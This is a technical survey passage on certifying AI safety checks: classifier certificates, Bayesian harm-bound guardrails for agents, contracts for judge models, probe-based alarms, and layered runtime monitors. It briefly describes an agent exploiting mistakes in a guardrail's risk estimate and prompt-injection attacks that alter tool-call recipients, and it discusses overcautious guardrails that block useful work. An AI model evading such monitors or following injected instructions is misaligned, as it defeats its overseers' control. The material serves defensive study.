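The formula is exact. Because $\sigma$ is increasing, the score is lowest where the weighted sum is lowest. Inside a box each coordinate can vary independently, so each term can take its own minimum, at $l_i$ if the weight is positive and at $u_i$ if it is negative. The calculation takes one pass through the $d$ coordinates. Methods that follow a region through every layer of a large language model either take too long or give limits too loose to be useful.

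For example, take $d=2$, weights $(2,-1)$, $b=-1$ and a threshold of 0.5. Suppose three known harmful prompts have the representations $(1,0)$, $(2,1)$ and $(3,2)$. Their scores are $\sigma(1)$, $\sigma(2)$ and $\sigma(3)$, or 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95, so the classifier flags all three. The smallest upright box around them runs from 1 to 3 on the first axis and from 0 to 2 on the second. Its lowest score, at the corner $(1,2)$, is $\sigma(2\cdot1 - 1\cdot2 - 1) = \sigma(-1)$, or 0.27. This is below the threshold, so the box fails, although none of the known prompts is at that corner.

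A tilted box does better. The three points lie on a diagonal line, so a box aligned with that line shrinks to the segment from $(1,0)$ to $(3,2)$. The lowest score on the segment is 0.73, so the box passes. Kezins and colleagues align their boxes with the main directions in which the harmful representations vary. They also rotate the weights, which leaves every score unchanged, so the calculation remains exact.

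### Every box failed

The team trained three toxicity classifiers, built on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They drew the boxes around 10,000 harmful examples from the Toxigen dataset. In every configuration, the boxes contained a point that the classifier would miss, whether the team used one box per model or several smaller boxes around clusters of similar prompts. Lowering the threshold until the classifier caught all 100 harmful prompts in a test set did not help.

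Some of the 10,000 known prompts themselves scored far below the threshold, so empty corners were not the only cause. The lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, against standard thresholds of 0.48, 0.37 and 0.80. A box around all the known prompts must fail if the classifier misses even one of them, so for the single boxes, running the classifier on the 10,000 prompts would have given the same result. The smaller boxes are harder to interpret because the clustering method can leave outlying prompts out of every box.

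The Llama classifier had caught all 100 harmful test prompts before it failed, but 100 prompts were too few to rule out such a failure. Even if its threshold had been fixed in advance, 100 clean results would support only a 3% limit on missed detections at 95% confidence, which allows 300 misses among 10,000 harmful prompts.

A useful box must also contain future harmful prompts. Kezins and colleagues built boxes from 9,900 prompts and checked them on 100 others. Llama's single box captured only 23% of the new harmful prompts, and splitting it into smaller boxes raised this to 28% at best. They attribute the low coverage to how widely Llama, the larger model, spreads harmful prompts across its representation space.

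The number of dimensions may explain much of it. Llama-3.1-8B represents a prompt with 4,096 numbers, and a new prompt falls outside the box if any one of them is out of range. For each number, the chance that a new prompt's value is above or below all 9,900 earlier ones is about 2 in 9,901. If the numbers were independent, a new prompt would have only a 44% chance of being in range on all 4,096. With 768 numbers, as in the smallest GPT-2, the chance would be 86%, and GPT-2's box captured 83%. So a box in a large model can miss most new harmful prompts even when they come from the same source as the old ones.

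A larger box can also include harmless prompts. GPT-2's single box already included a large share of the harmless test prompts. If that box had passed, the certificate would have proved that the classifier blocks those harmless prompts too.

The probabilistic version replaces the box with a mixture of bell-shaped distributions fitted to the harmful representations, then calculates how much of that mixture scores above the threshold. The optimal threshold in the table balances missed detections against false alarms, and the pessimistic threshold is low enough to catch all 100 harmful test prompts.

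| Classifier | Test prompts caught, optimal threshold | Share certified, optimal threshold | Share certified, pessimistic threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 85% | 90% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| BERT | 86% | 55% | 100% |

BERT caught 86% of the harmful test prompts, but the certificate covers only 55%. The certified shares describe the fitted distribution, so their accuracy depends on the fit. Llama required a simpler version of the method that ignores correlations between coordinates. The method also loses the main advantage of a region bound, because it again depends on how often each kind of input occurs.

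### From representations back to prompts

If a box had passed, the certificate would guarantee that the classifier flags every prompt whose representation lies inside it, but it wouldn't show which prompts those are. The proof covers only the classification head, not the language model that produces the representation. If an attacker rewords a threat until its representation leaves the box, the certificate no longer covers it. A developer can check at run time whether a prompt's representation is in the box, but computing the classifier's score from that representation takes only one more step.

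When a box fails, the calculation finds a point in it that the classifier would miss. The researchers can't turn that point back into text, and there may be no prompt that produces it.

Sentences with different meanings can also end up in the same region. *NLP Verification* (2024) gives the example of a system that has to recognise when a user is asking whether it is human. A proof might show that the system classifies every point in a region around one such question as asking this. But if the language model places an unrelated sentence in that region, the proof guarantees that the system will misclassify that sentence.

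### Reliable learning

Proving that a verdict stays constant does not prove that it is correct. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, point out that a classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly stable. To certify that a verdict on an unlabelled input is correct, a developer needs an assumption that connects that input to labelled ones.

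Reliable learning assumes that the true rule for labelling inputs belongs to a declared set of rules, the hypothesis class. The learner keeps every rule in the class that fits all the labelled examples. It certifies a verdict only where all the remaining rules agree, and otherwise abstains. Since the true rule is one of those remaining, a certified verdict must be correct.

Suppose a safety team assumes that a message is harmful exactly when some severity measure reaches an unknown cut-off. In the labelled data, the most severe harmless message measures 0.3 and the least severe harmful one measures 0.6. The cut-off must lie between them, so the learner can certify everything up to 0.3 as harmless and everything from 0.6 upwards as harmful. It abstains on messages in between.

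The guarantee holds for each message separately, whatever distribution the messages come from. If the traffic changes, more messages may fall between 0.3 and 0.6, which would cause more abstentions but no errors. Balcan and colleagues also prove that no learner with the same guarantee can certify more inputs than this one.

An extension of the method handles attackers who can alter an input. With each verdict, the learner outputs a radius within which alterations can't make the verdict wrong. For example, a message that measures 0.75 is 0.15 above the uncertain zone, so the learner can certify that the original message was harmful if the attacker changed it by less than 0.15.

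The guarantee fails if the true rule is outside the class. Suppose some messages above 0.9 are harmless news reports that quote threats. Then no single cut-off is correct, but the learner still certifies those reports as harmful. If the labelled data contain no such report, the error cannot be detected from the data.

A larger class makes the assumption safer but makes the learner abstain more often. If the class contained every possible rule, the rules that fit the labelled data would disagree about every unlabelled message, and the learner could certify nothing new. A large neural network comes close to this extreme, since it can fit the same training data in many ways that give different results on other inputs. Balcan and colleagues prove that the certified region is large for much simpler classes, such as rules that separate the labels with a flat boundary.

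### A bound on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to a guardrail that checks an AI agent's actions before the agent takes them. Here the candidates are theories of how the world works. Each theory $\theta$ predicts what the guardrail will observe and how likely a proposed action is to cause harm. The guardrail starts with a prior weight $P(\theta)$ for each theory. As observations arrive, it uses Bayes' rule to update the prior to a posterior weight, giving more weight to theories that predicted the observations well.

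The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior weight. It keeps each theory that holds at least a share $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. It then uses the highest harm probability that any of these theories predicts. If $\theta^*$ is the true theory and $\alpha < \delta\,P(\theta^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$P(\text{harm} \mid x, \theta^*) \;\le\; \max_{\theta \,\text{kept}} P(\text{harm} \mid x, \theta)$$

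at every time step and in every context $x$, where each probability also takes past observations into account.

The proof depends on showing that the guardrail is unlikely ever to discard the true theory. Misleading observations can lower the true theory's posterior weight, but when the observations come from that theory, the expected value of 1 divided by the weight never increases. Ville's inequality then implies that the probability that the weight ever falls below $\delta\,P(\theta^*)$ is at most $\delta$. As long as the weight stays above that level, the guardrail keeps the true theory, so the highest prediction among the kept theories is at least as high as the true theory's.

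Unlike the calibration methods, this bound does not require independent or exchangeable observations, and it holds whichever actions the agent proposes. The paper has another bound for independent observations, which holds once there are enough of them, but the result doesn't give the number needed.

Taking the maximum also helps when the data can't distinguish between two theories. One theory might predict when harm occurs, while another predicts when someone records it. As long as the recording works, both fit the data equally well, so their relative probability doesn't change. With a small enough $\alpha$, the guardrail is likely to keep both, so it can reject an action that would tamper with the records.

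This protection requires a guardrail cautious enough to account for very unlikely theories. If the true theory has a prior weight of 1% and $\delta$ is 5%, $\alpha$ must be below 0.05%. Bengio and colleagues tested different values of $\alpha$ in a simulated game with ten possible actions, in which too high a reward caused an explosion and ended the game. They gave equal prior weight to 1,024 theories about the rewards. With $\alpha$ close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rejected few actions, and explosions were frequent. At $\delta = 5\%$, the guarantee requires $\alpha$ below about 0.00005, which is at the cautious end of this range.

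The bound also assumes exact posterior weights, which could be computed in the game but not for a realistic set of theories. The researchers expect to approximate the weights with a neural network and list the resulting errors as an open problem. For example, an agent might learn to propose actions that exploit mistakes in the risk estimate.

### If the true theory is missing

In the game, the true theory was always one of the 1,024, but a real guardrail's list might not include it. The true theory's prior weight is then zero, so no positive $\alpha$ satisfies $\alpha < \delta \cdot 0$ and the bound guarantees nothing.

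More data need not help. Bengio and colleagues give an example with a fair coin and only two theories, which put the chance of heads at $p$ and $1-p$. If $p$ is 70%, each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 70% theory by 7/3, and each tail divides them by the same amount. Ten more tails than heads is not unusual after 100 tosses, but it makes the odds almost 4,800 to 1 in favour of the 30% theory. If the coin keeps landing at random, the guardrail will forever switch between giving almost all the probability to one false theory and giving it to the other. If heads means harm and $\alpha = 0.1\%$, then after those ten extra tails the guardrail would discard the 70% theory and estimate the risk at 30%, when it is really 50%.

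One reply in the paper is that the posterior still settles on the theories closest to the truth, meaning those that predict the observations best on average. This result is for independent observations, and it is not enough to make the bound hold. In the coin example, both theories are equally close to the truth, and the posterior keeps swinging between them. Even a unique closest theory would not be enough, because a theory can predict ordinary observations well and be badly wrong about a rare harm. *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (2026) found that, in a class of statistical estimation problems, small changes in the prior can stop the posterior from settling on the closest value.

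*Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that Bayesian updating limits how much worse the combined predictions can be than those of any theory on the list, even if the true theory is missing. Their total log loss can exceed that of a theory with 1% prior weight by at most $\log 100$. However, the guardrail could incur all of that excess loss on a single event by rating it a hundred times less likely than that theory does. The same work warns that without the true theory, probabilities may be miscalibrated and estimates of unobserved quantities may be bad, which matters here because harm is often unobserved. A better prior does not always help, since *Things Bayes can't do* (2016) proves that in some cases where the true theory is missing, Bayesian predictors with any prior remain far from the best achievable performance.

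Another reply is to make the list so broad that the truth must be on it. Bengio describes the result in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* as assuming "a sufficiently broad prior". In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a predictor whose theories can use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length. They still require at least one theory to be correct, but argue that such a language could express every known scientific model.

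Even a very broad class of environments can exclude the true one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) discusses AIXI, an idealised agent that considers essentially every environment a computer could simulate. No computer can run AIXI itself, so if its surroundings contain another AIXI, the true environment is not among those it considers. This particular argument does not apply to real AI systems, because they are computer programs. *Embedded Agency* gives a more practical argument that does apply to them. A guardrail is part of the world it models, so a complete model of the world would have to include the guardrail in full detail.

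Broadening the set of theories in response to the objection about missing theories also makes the guardrail more cautious, which strengthens the objection about overcaution. The 2026 proposal gives theories prior weights that fall exponentially with length. If each extra bit halves the weight, a true theory that takes 100 bits to write down has a weight of around $2^{-100}$. With $\delta = 5\%$, $\alpha$ would have to be below about $4 \times 10^{-32}$. At that setting, a far-fetched theory could block an action despite overwhelming evidence against that theory.

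Participants in the LessWrong forum discussion *Bengio's alignment proposal towards a cautious scientist AI* anticipated this problem in an earlier version of the idea. One wrote that an AI that allows for every possible definition of harm would be safe but useless. Another suggested a theory that would be hard to rule out, namely that harm occurs whenever humans don't understand what is going on. A guardrail that kept this theory would block any action too complex for people to follow. A third thought an overcautious AI would be acceptable at first because it could still do useful research, but expected programmers to reduce its caution until it did something useful. In the harm bound, reducing caution means raising $\alpha$, possibly beyond the point where the guarantee holds.

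The 2026 paper avoids part of the dispute by making a weaker claim. Its safety result is relative to the posterior, not to the truth. It concerns whether training is likely to produce a predictor that departs from the ideal Bayesian estimate in a coordinated, harmful way. In the paper, whether the ideal estimate itself accounts for the relevant dangers is a separate question. That question still matters to anyone who relies on the guardrail's verdicts, because a predictor could match the ideal estimate perfectly and still underestimate the harm.

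A more direct remedy would be to stop requiring a complete and correct theory. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues listed bounds based on partial explanations as an open problem. It might help to let each hypothesis be a set of probability distributions and to judge an action by the worst case within the set. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) implements this general kind of planning for finite problems. In the coin example, a guardrail could use the single hypothesis that the chance of heads is between 30% and 70%. The fair coin satisfies it, and the worst case puts the risk at 70%, above the true 50%. The guardrail no longer needs the exact chance of heads on its list, but it still depends on the true chance being inside the declared range.

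## How is an operating envelope written down as a contract?

Anyone who relies on an evaluator's error bound needs to know exactly when it applies. A developer can record this in an assume-guarantee contract, with one line for each condition the proof depends on.

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposed extending the operational design domain (ODD) from automated driving to AI in general. Khlaaf argued that a general-purpose model has too many applications for anyone to assess its safety without an ODD. Aviation regulators, for comparison, certify a particular aircraft design, not vehicles in general. Khlaaf's list of things to declare includes the application, the people involved, the system's interfaces and data, and protected characteristics such as age and language. The list is a checklist for finding risks, so it doesn't set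 the numerical conditions that an error bound also needs.

### A contract for one judge

Suppose a judge model marks a chatbot's answers correct or incorrect, and abstains when its confidence is low. Its developer has shown, with 95% confidence, that at most 1% of its verdicts on general-knowledge questions and 5% of those on programming questions are wrong. The contract's assumptions and procedures might look like this, with lengths in tokens, the word fragments that language models process:

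| Line | Declared condition | Where to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Language | English, according to a named language detector | One input |
| Length | At most 2,000 tokens for question and answer together | One input |
| Task types | General knowledge or programming | One input |
| Proportions | Programming makes up 7% to 13% of each week's questions | A population of inputs |
| Source of the answers | The first answer from one named chatbot version | Records of use |
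| Judge version and prompt | One named model version, with fixed settings and an exact prompt | Records of use |
| Token budget | Up to 1,000 tokens of reasoning per verdict | Records of use |
| Unit of decision | One answer to one question | Records of use |
| Fallback | A person marks every answer that fails a check or on which the judge abstains | Records of use |

Software can check language, length and task type before the judge runs. The contract names a language detector because "English" is not precise enough. For example, a question about a French poem may contain both English and French. If the developer used the same detector to select the calibration set, the condition means the same thing in calibration and in use.

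A single question can't show whether programming makes up 10% of the traffic. Even if it does, a random sample of 1,000 questions will often contain anywhere from 81 to 119 programming questions by chance. The contract therefore needs to state a range for programming's share and a period over which to measure it. If the top of the range is 13%, the average error within the range is at most $0.87 \times 1\% + 0.13 \times 5\% = 1.52\%$.

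The remaining lines depend on how people set up and use the judge, which the text of a question doesn't reveal. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), a study of judge models under different deployment conditions, gives an example of a precise version line by listing one evaluator as Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the randomness setting at zero and extended thinking turned off. This evaluator uses one prompt for test items with an annotated error and another for items without, so a contract would have to treat it as two evaluators, each with its own bound. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) surveys default judge prompts and warns that its findings do not necessarily apply to the modified versions that companies deploy.

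The token budget belongs in the contract because a judge that has to stop reasoning early may give a different verdict. So does the source of the answers, since an updated chatbot may make mistakes that are harder to spot. The contract should also state the unit of decision, because earlier guarantees for judge models cover only a choice between two answers, as Li and colleagues point out. A developer who uses such a judge to pick the best of ten answers has no bound, even if every answer meets the conditions on language and length.

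The fallback line determines what happens to cases the judge doesn't decide. If they go to a human grader, the judge's error bound doesn't cover the grader's mistakes. If the fallback is automated, a developer can extend the bound to it by calibrating the fallback too. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a judge that first relies on what it learned in training. If its confidence is below a threshold, it searches the web and judges again, with a second calibrated threshold. Its error bound covers judgments made with and without the search.

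The judge's contract should treat low confidence as a trigger that obliges the judge to abstain, not as an assumption. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) explains the distinction using an agent that issues refunds. One assumption about the agent's surroundings is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data. A refund request is a trigger, which creates an obligation under the guarantee. If the judge's contract assumed high confidence, it would guarantee nothing when confidence was low, not even that the judge would abstain.

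The contract also assumes that there is no conditional shift. This assumption fits none of the table's three categories because checking it requires fresh labels, so the contract should also have an expiry date.

### Gao's Operational Validity Contract

Gao designed a contract for activation probes that raise alarms about AI agents. The Operational Validity Contract has eight fields, shown here for a probe that predicts whether the language model Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request:

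| Field | What it specifies | Refusal example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What the probe predicts | Whether the model will refuse |
| Observability | What a rival method without the probe may use | The text of the request |
| Identity | Which items count as the same case | Repeats of one request |
| Timing | When the probe takes its reading | Before the model starts its reply |
| Unit | What counts as one opportunity for a false alarm | One distinct request |
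| Comparator | The rival method | Word patterns and another model's forecasts |
| Calibration | The data and rule that set the threshold | 372 requests that the model did not refuse |
| Cost | Computing, human review and wrongful blocking | Only partly measured |

The identity field mattered in this example because 207 of the 969 distinct requests in the published test set were also in the training set. Gao therefore reported separate results for the other 762.

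The unit field can change the error rate far more. Suppose a monitor raises a false alarm on 5% of checks, and an agent's task involves ten checks. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm during a safe task is $1-(1-0.05)^{10}$, or 40%. With 20 checks, it is 64%. Without independence, the rate for ten checks could be anywhere from 5% to 50%, and testing more individual checks would not narrow this range. A bound per check therefore must be converted before it can be used as a bound per task.

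The contract requires a comparator because the probe's input is computed from text. If the comparator can use all of that text, the probe has no extra information, although it may need less compute or be easier to train. Comparing the two shows whether the probe adds anything in practice.

Gao then defines three levels of claim. "Representation accessibility" means that the probe can rank unseen cases by risk. "Restricted predictive value" means that it also improves on the comparator by more than chance would explain. The highest level, "alarm-policy validity", requires the developer to fix an alarm threshold using independent data. The alarm must then stay within its false-alarm limit and catch enough bad cases in a sufficiently large test.

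None of the four test settings reached the highest level. Two of them, refusal prediction and a dataset of high-stakes messages, reached restricted predictive value. For the highest level, Gao required a detection rate of at least 80% at false-alarm limits of both 5% and 10%. A monitor that combined the probe with the comparator caught 64% of high-stakes messages at the 5% limit and 74% at the 10% limit. On the 762 new requests, it caught 71% and 77% of refusals. Better detection would not have raised these two settings to the highest level, because no one had fixed the minimum test size in advance. The other two, AgentDojo and ST-WebAgentBench, remained at the lowest level because adding the probe gave no reliable improvement over the comparator.

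The 80% requirement was Gao's own choice, and the settings were not a random sample of monitors. The results show that a probe can rank cases well and still lack the evidence to support an alarm, but not that such alarms cannot work.

### Separate limits for named groups

The judge's contract has separate limits for general and programming questions because an overall limit can hide a high error rate in a small group. Rahman and colleagues prove how high that rate can be. Let $p_r$ be group $r$'s share of all cases, $V(r)$ its error rate and $\alpha$ the overall limit. The overall error rate is a weighted average of the groups' rates, none of which is negative, so

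$$p_r V(r) \;\le\; \sum_s p_s V(s) \;\le\; \alpha, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad V(r) \le \frac{\alpha}{p_r}.$$

The group's error rate reaches this maximum if every error falls in the group. In the tool-call tests, target fields such as an email's recipient have a 12% share, so a 1% overall limit gives them a maximum of $1\%/0.12$, the roughly 8% mentioned earlier. Programming questions make up 10% of the judge's traffic, so the same limit gives them a maximum of 10%.

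A developer could instead tighten the overall limit, but a method that uses only average errors can't distinguish a changed recipient from a changed sentence in the email's body. Rahman and colleagues construct two situations with identical scores and average errors, where all the errors are in target fields in one and in ordinary content in the other. The method must behave identically in both, so it can guarantee an error rate of at most 1% for target fields only by keeping the overall rate to 0.12%.

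This takes hardly any more data. Under the +1 rule of conformal risk control, a 0.12% limit needs at least 833 calibration fields, while a separate 1% limit needs 99 target fields, which takes about 825 fields in total. However, the method has to block more fields of every kind, even if attackers never touch the target fields.

Rahman and colleagues call their method of separate limits role-stratified risk control. A detector measures how much more closely a field resembles untrusted text, such as a web page, than it resembles the user's request. If the score is above the threshold for that type, the system either restores a trusted value or rejects the field. The researchers replayed recorded runs of six language models under attack:

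| Method | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, rejecting flagged calls | Tasks completed, restoring trusted values | Harmless fields changed or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0% |
| One overall limit | 6.0% | 27.4% | 35.0% | 16.4% |
| Separate limits | 0.0% | 9.9% | 25.2% | 30.6% |

The overall limit was a loose 10%, so some of the difference comes from stricter limits rather than the grouping. Another experiment gave every method the same 1% goal for target fields. The single-threshold methods let through violations in up to 21.2% of target fields, or reduced task completion to as little as 0.4%. Separate limits kept violations between 0.0% and 0.3%, with 9.4% to 14.9% of tasks completed. This experiment used a diagnostic detector with access to the attacker's goal, which a deployed system would not have.

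Grouping mattered more than the conformal calibration rule. The researchers applied fixed thresholds to eight new combinations of attacks and models, with a 2% limit on target fields. Separate thresholds for each group met the limit in all eight, whether or not the researchers had used the conformal rule to set them.

Attacked fields may also need a separate limit. In these tests, attackers tried to influence 85% to 94% of target fields, depending on the model. If they tried to influence only 1% in a real deployment, a 1% limit over all target fields would hold even if every attack succeeded. Calibrating on attacked fields alone gives a limit that doesn't depend on how common attacks are.

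### Chains of contracts

An evaluator is usually one part of a larger system. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that building and verifying a faithful model of a whole system with learned components is generally intractable. Engineers can instead verify each component under its own assumptions, then check that each component's guarantee satisfies the next one's assumptions.

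In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) apply this to AI agents. Their example is a care-home robot that must visit three residents without disturbing their rest. A user layer checks the robot's plan against the request and the home's rules, and guarantees that the plan includes only authorised rooms. An operational layer assumes this guarantee holds and uses sensors to check that conditions are within the robot's ODD. For example, it blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. A functional layer assumes that the robot is inside its ODD and below a maximum speed, and controls its movements to prevent collisions.

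Write $A_i$ and $G_i$ for the assumption and guarantee of component $i$, in a chain where each $G_i$ implies $A_{i+1}$. Let $p_i$ be the probability that component $i$ keeps its contract, meaning that $A_i \Rightarrow G_i$ holds in a given run. It breaks the contract with probability $1-p_i$. The chance that at least one of $k$ components does so is at most the sum of these probabilities, so

$$\Pr(\text{all } k \text{ contracts hold}) \;\ge\; 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{k}(1-p_i) \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i - (k-1).$$

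If $A_1$ is true and every contract holds, then $G_1$ makes $A_2$ true, which gives $G_2$, and so on to the end of the chain.

Suppose a filter passes only English questions with probability 0.99, a judge then gives the right verdict with probability 0.99, and the release software acts on the verdict correctly with probability 0.995. All three work with probability at least $0.99 + 0.99 + 0.995 - 2 = 0.975$, whether or not their failures are independent. Assuming independence would raise the figure only to 0.9752.

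The first assumption, $A_1$, needs its own evidence. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned components, also counts a run as satisfying a contract when the assumption fails. By that measure, if half of a judge's cases fall outside its envelope and it errs on 2% of the rest, it satisfies its contract 99% of the time. If $A_1$ holds in only 98% of runs, the guaranteed figure for the chain falls from 97.5% to 95.5%.

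The chances of a calibration being wrong add up in the same way. If each of the three probabilities comes from a calibration with 95% confidence, all three hold at once with only 85% confidence. Calibrating each one at about 98.3% would restore 95%.

Statistical contracts also require each component to pass on the mix of cases that the next one assumes. Suppose a company adds a filter that correctly removes medical and legal questions, which make up half of the general ones. Programming questions then rise from 10% to 18% of the judge's input, which is outside the declared range. Although the filter has made no mistakes, its guarantee does not satisfy the judge's assumption.

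Bensalem and colleagues use illustrative probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 for the robot, which give a lower bound of 77%. The whole chain can't be more reliable than its least reliable layer. However, the bound depends on the sum of the probabilities, so a two-point gain in one layer offsets a two-point loss in another. Their statement that strengthening one layer can't compensate for a gap in another is therefore too strong for this bound.

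The simple sum is safe to use. They also give a supposedly tighter bound, which adds the probabilities that each pair of layers fails together but fails to subtract the probability that all three fail together. In their example, this "lower bound" is 83.0%, which is above the exact value they calculate, 82.6%.

A developer who replaces one component doesn't have to verify the rest again if the new contract refines the old one. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) defines refinement as $A_{\text{new}} \supseteq A_{\text{old}}$ and $G_{\text{new}} \subseteq G_{\text{old}}$, which means the new component must work under all the old conditions and guarantee at least as much. For example, a judge that accepts only 1,000 tokens doesn't refine a contract that allows 2,000, even if it is more accurate than the old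 judge.

### Are three layers necessary?

Bensalem and colleagues claim that an agent needs at least three separately certified layers because the information to be checked becomes available at different times. The plan has to be checked before the agent acts, since physical actions are often irreversible. The state of the surroundings is unknown until the sensors report it, and the robot's path doesn't exist until the robot moves. They conclude that any design with fewer layers must either leave one of these checks incomplete or recreate the three layers inside a single component.

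The second alternative makes the claim hard to refute. A single program that runs all three checks at the right times would be as safe as separate layers, but under that alternative it counts as a hidden three-layer design. Separate layers let an auditor measure each layer's reliability, which is a good reason to prefer them but doesn't show that other designs are unsafe.

The argument also rules out certifying the robot in advance for the worst case as too restrictive. That is a judgement about usefulness, and a slow robot in an empty warehouse might still be useful under such limits. The number three does not apply to every evaluator, because a judge that marks a finished text has all its input from the start and controls no movement.

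One alternative view they discuss is training a model to be safe from end to end, which they regard as complementary. They think learning is unlikely to replace the layers, but concede that this is an open question. They also acknowledge that three checks in sequence may be too slow for fast control, and that an overcautious layer could satisfy its contract by blocking every action.

The paper has no experiment comparing one layer with three. It cites a benchmark on which none of sixteen agents scored above 60% for safety, with much lower scores for behaviour than for content. The researchers say this is consistent with their argument but does not prove it. The evidence supports checking different things at different times, but not a universal minimum of three layers.

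### Computing the weakest sufficient assumption

In the examples so far, people chose the assumptions, but software can sometimes derive from the rest of the system what a component must do. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) covers one such operation, the quotient, which gives the contract that a missing component must satisfy.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, did this for an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images, and a controller uses the estimates to steer. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and never turn more than 35 degrees from it.

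The researchers modelled the controller and the aircraft's motion as a finite set of states, with rules for moving between them. They left the network out and let its estimates take any value. An algorithm then marked the states that break a safety rule and worked backwards to find every sequence of estimates that could lead to one. The remaining sequences form the weakest sufficient assumption. The system is safe if the network produces only these sequences, and can become unsafe if it produces any others.

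This assumption can be much easier to satisfy than perfect accuracy. In the coarsest model, position and heading have three possible values each, so there are nine possible estimates. When the aircraft is to the right of the centre line and pointing further right, three of the nine estimates are safe because they all make the controller turn left, even though two of them are wrong. This model has 99 states and the assumption has 7. With 303 possible estimates, the model has 92,709 states and the assumption has 301, and the calculation took 82 seconds.

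Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that the network meets the assumption, because the network is too complex and nobody can model every camera image. Instead, they use the assumption as a run-time monitor that aborts if the estimates leave the safe sequences. They calculated the probability of an abort from error rates measured on 11,108 images. This probability approached 1 as the aircraft ran longer, although it rose much more slowly with a more accurate network.

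The monitor can use the estimates alone because the model specifies the aircraft's starting position and how each steering command moves the aircraft. Given the model, a sequence of estimates determines where the aircraft is. If the real aircraft skids on ice and the model doesn't account for ice, the guarantee no longer applies.

The same calculation is possible for a judge if the surrounding system is simple enough. Suppose an application releases an answer only when two calls to the judge both accept it, and it must never release a wrong answer. The weakest sufficient assumption is that at least one call rejects each wrong answer, so neither call has to be right every time. But a monitor that has only the verdicts can't check this, because nothing in the model connects them to whether the answer is right. The only rule it could enforce with certainty is that the two calls never both accept,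 and then the application would release nothing. To cover harm to users, the calculation would also need a formal model of what people do with wrong answers.

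## Can input validation keep an evaluator inside its envelope?

A gate is a check that accepts or rejects each input before anyone relies on the evaluator's verdict. In the judge's contract, a gate could enforce the conditions on language, length and task type, and send everything it rejects to the fallback. A gate can wrongly reject an input inside the operating envelope, which wastes a good verdict. It can also leak, by accepting an input from outside the envelope, where the error bound doesn't apply.

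### Checks with exact rules

Length is the easiest condition to enforce. Software counts the tokens exactly and rejects anything over 2,000. The language check is just as exact, because the contract defines English as whatever a named detector labels English. A French message that the detector mislabels as English therefore counts as inside the envelope.

*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) lists input ranges and frequencies among the things a simple monitor can observe. Such checks add almost no error, but they enforce only the limits someone has written down. A 300-token programming question in English passes all of them, even if it concerns a programming language that did not appear in calibration.

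Some conditions concern the order of inputs. For the GPS program described earlier, Sokolsky and colleagues use an automaton, a machine with a finite set of states that changes state with each value it receives. Theirs accepts a timestamp, then a latitude, then a longitude, and repeats. It raises an alarm if a latitude is outside −90 to 90, a longitude is outside −180 to 180, or a timestamp is earlier than the previous one. A similar automaton could check that an AI agent obtains approval before every payment.

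An algorithm extracts the skeleton of the automaton from the program's own code, and people add the rules on range and order. Before deployment, another check establishes that the automaton accepts every sequence the contract allows, so it never rejects a valid input. But it can accept invalid ones. It receives only the values that the program has already read, so it doesn't detect missing line breaks. Comparing the automaton with the contract gives the forbidden sequences that it would accept. Sokolsky and colleagues consider it harder to work out which of these do any damage. One remedy they suggest is to end the data with a count of the points, which would reveal that some were missing.

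### Learned monitors of ODD exit

Sometimes nobody can write the conditions down. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, point out that engineers usually know what an autonomous system must do, but not all the conditions in which it will do it. Their example is another camera-guided taxiing aircraft, which uses TaxiNet, an experimental network from Boeing. The aircraft might be required never to stay more than 2.5 metres off the centre line for more than 10 time steps. Rain, the time of day or skid marks on the runway could affect whether it succeeds.

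The team's toolkit, VerifAI, learns these conditions from simulations. A short program describes the situations to try, with, for example, any time from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m., rain in a third of cases, and a starting position up to 8 metres to either side of the line. VerifAI runs many of them in a flight simulator and records which ones break the requirement.

VerifAI then turns the recordings into training data for a monitor. It keeps only what the aircraft can measure reliably in operation, such as the weather and the time. Torfah and colleagues suggest leaving out the camera images and the network's own estimates. VerifAI cuts each run into short windows and labels each window by what happened a little later, so that the monitor can warn early enough for a person to take over. The window must be long enough to show whether the skid marks are a small patch, from which the aircraft recovers,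 or a long stretch that could push it off the runway.

Identical windows can have different outcomes, which causes errors that no learning algorithm can remove. Suppose the aircraft leaves the line in 3 out of 100 runs with the same readings. The monitor has to treat all 100 alike, so it either raises 97 false alarms or misses 3 failures. The simulator also causes errors, because the monitor can't learn about a hazard that the simulator lacks.

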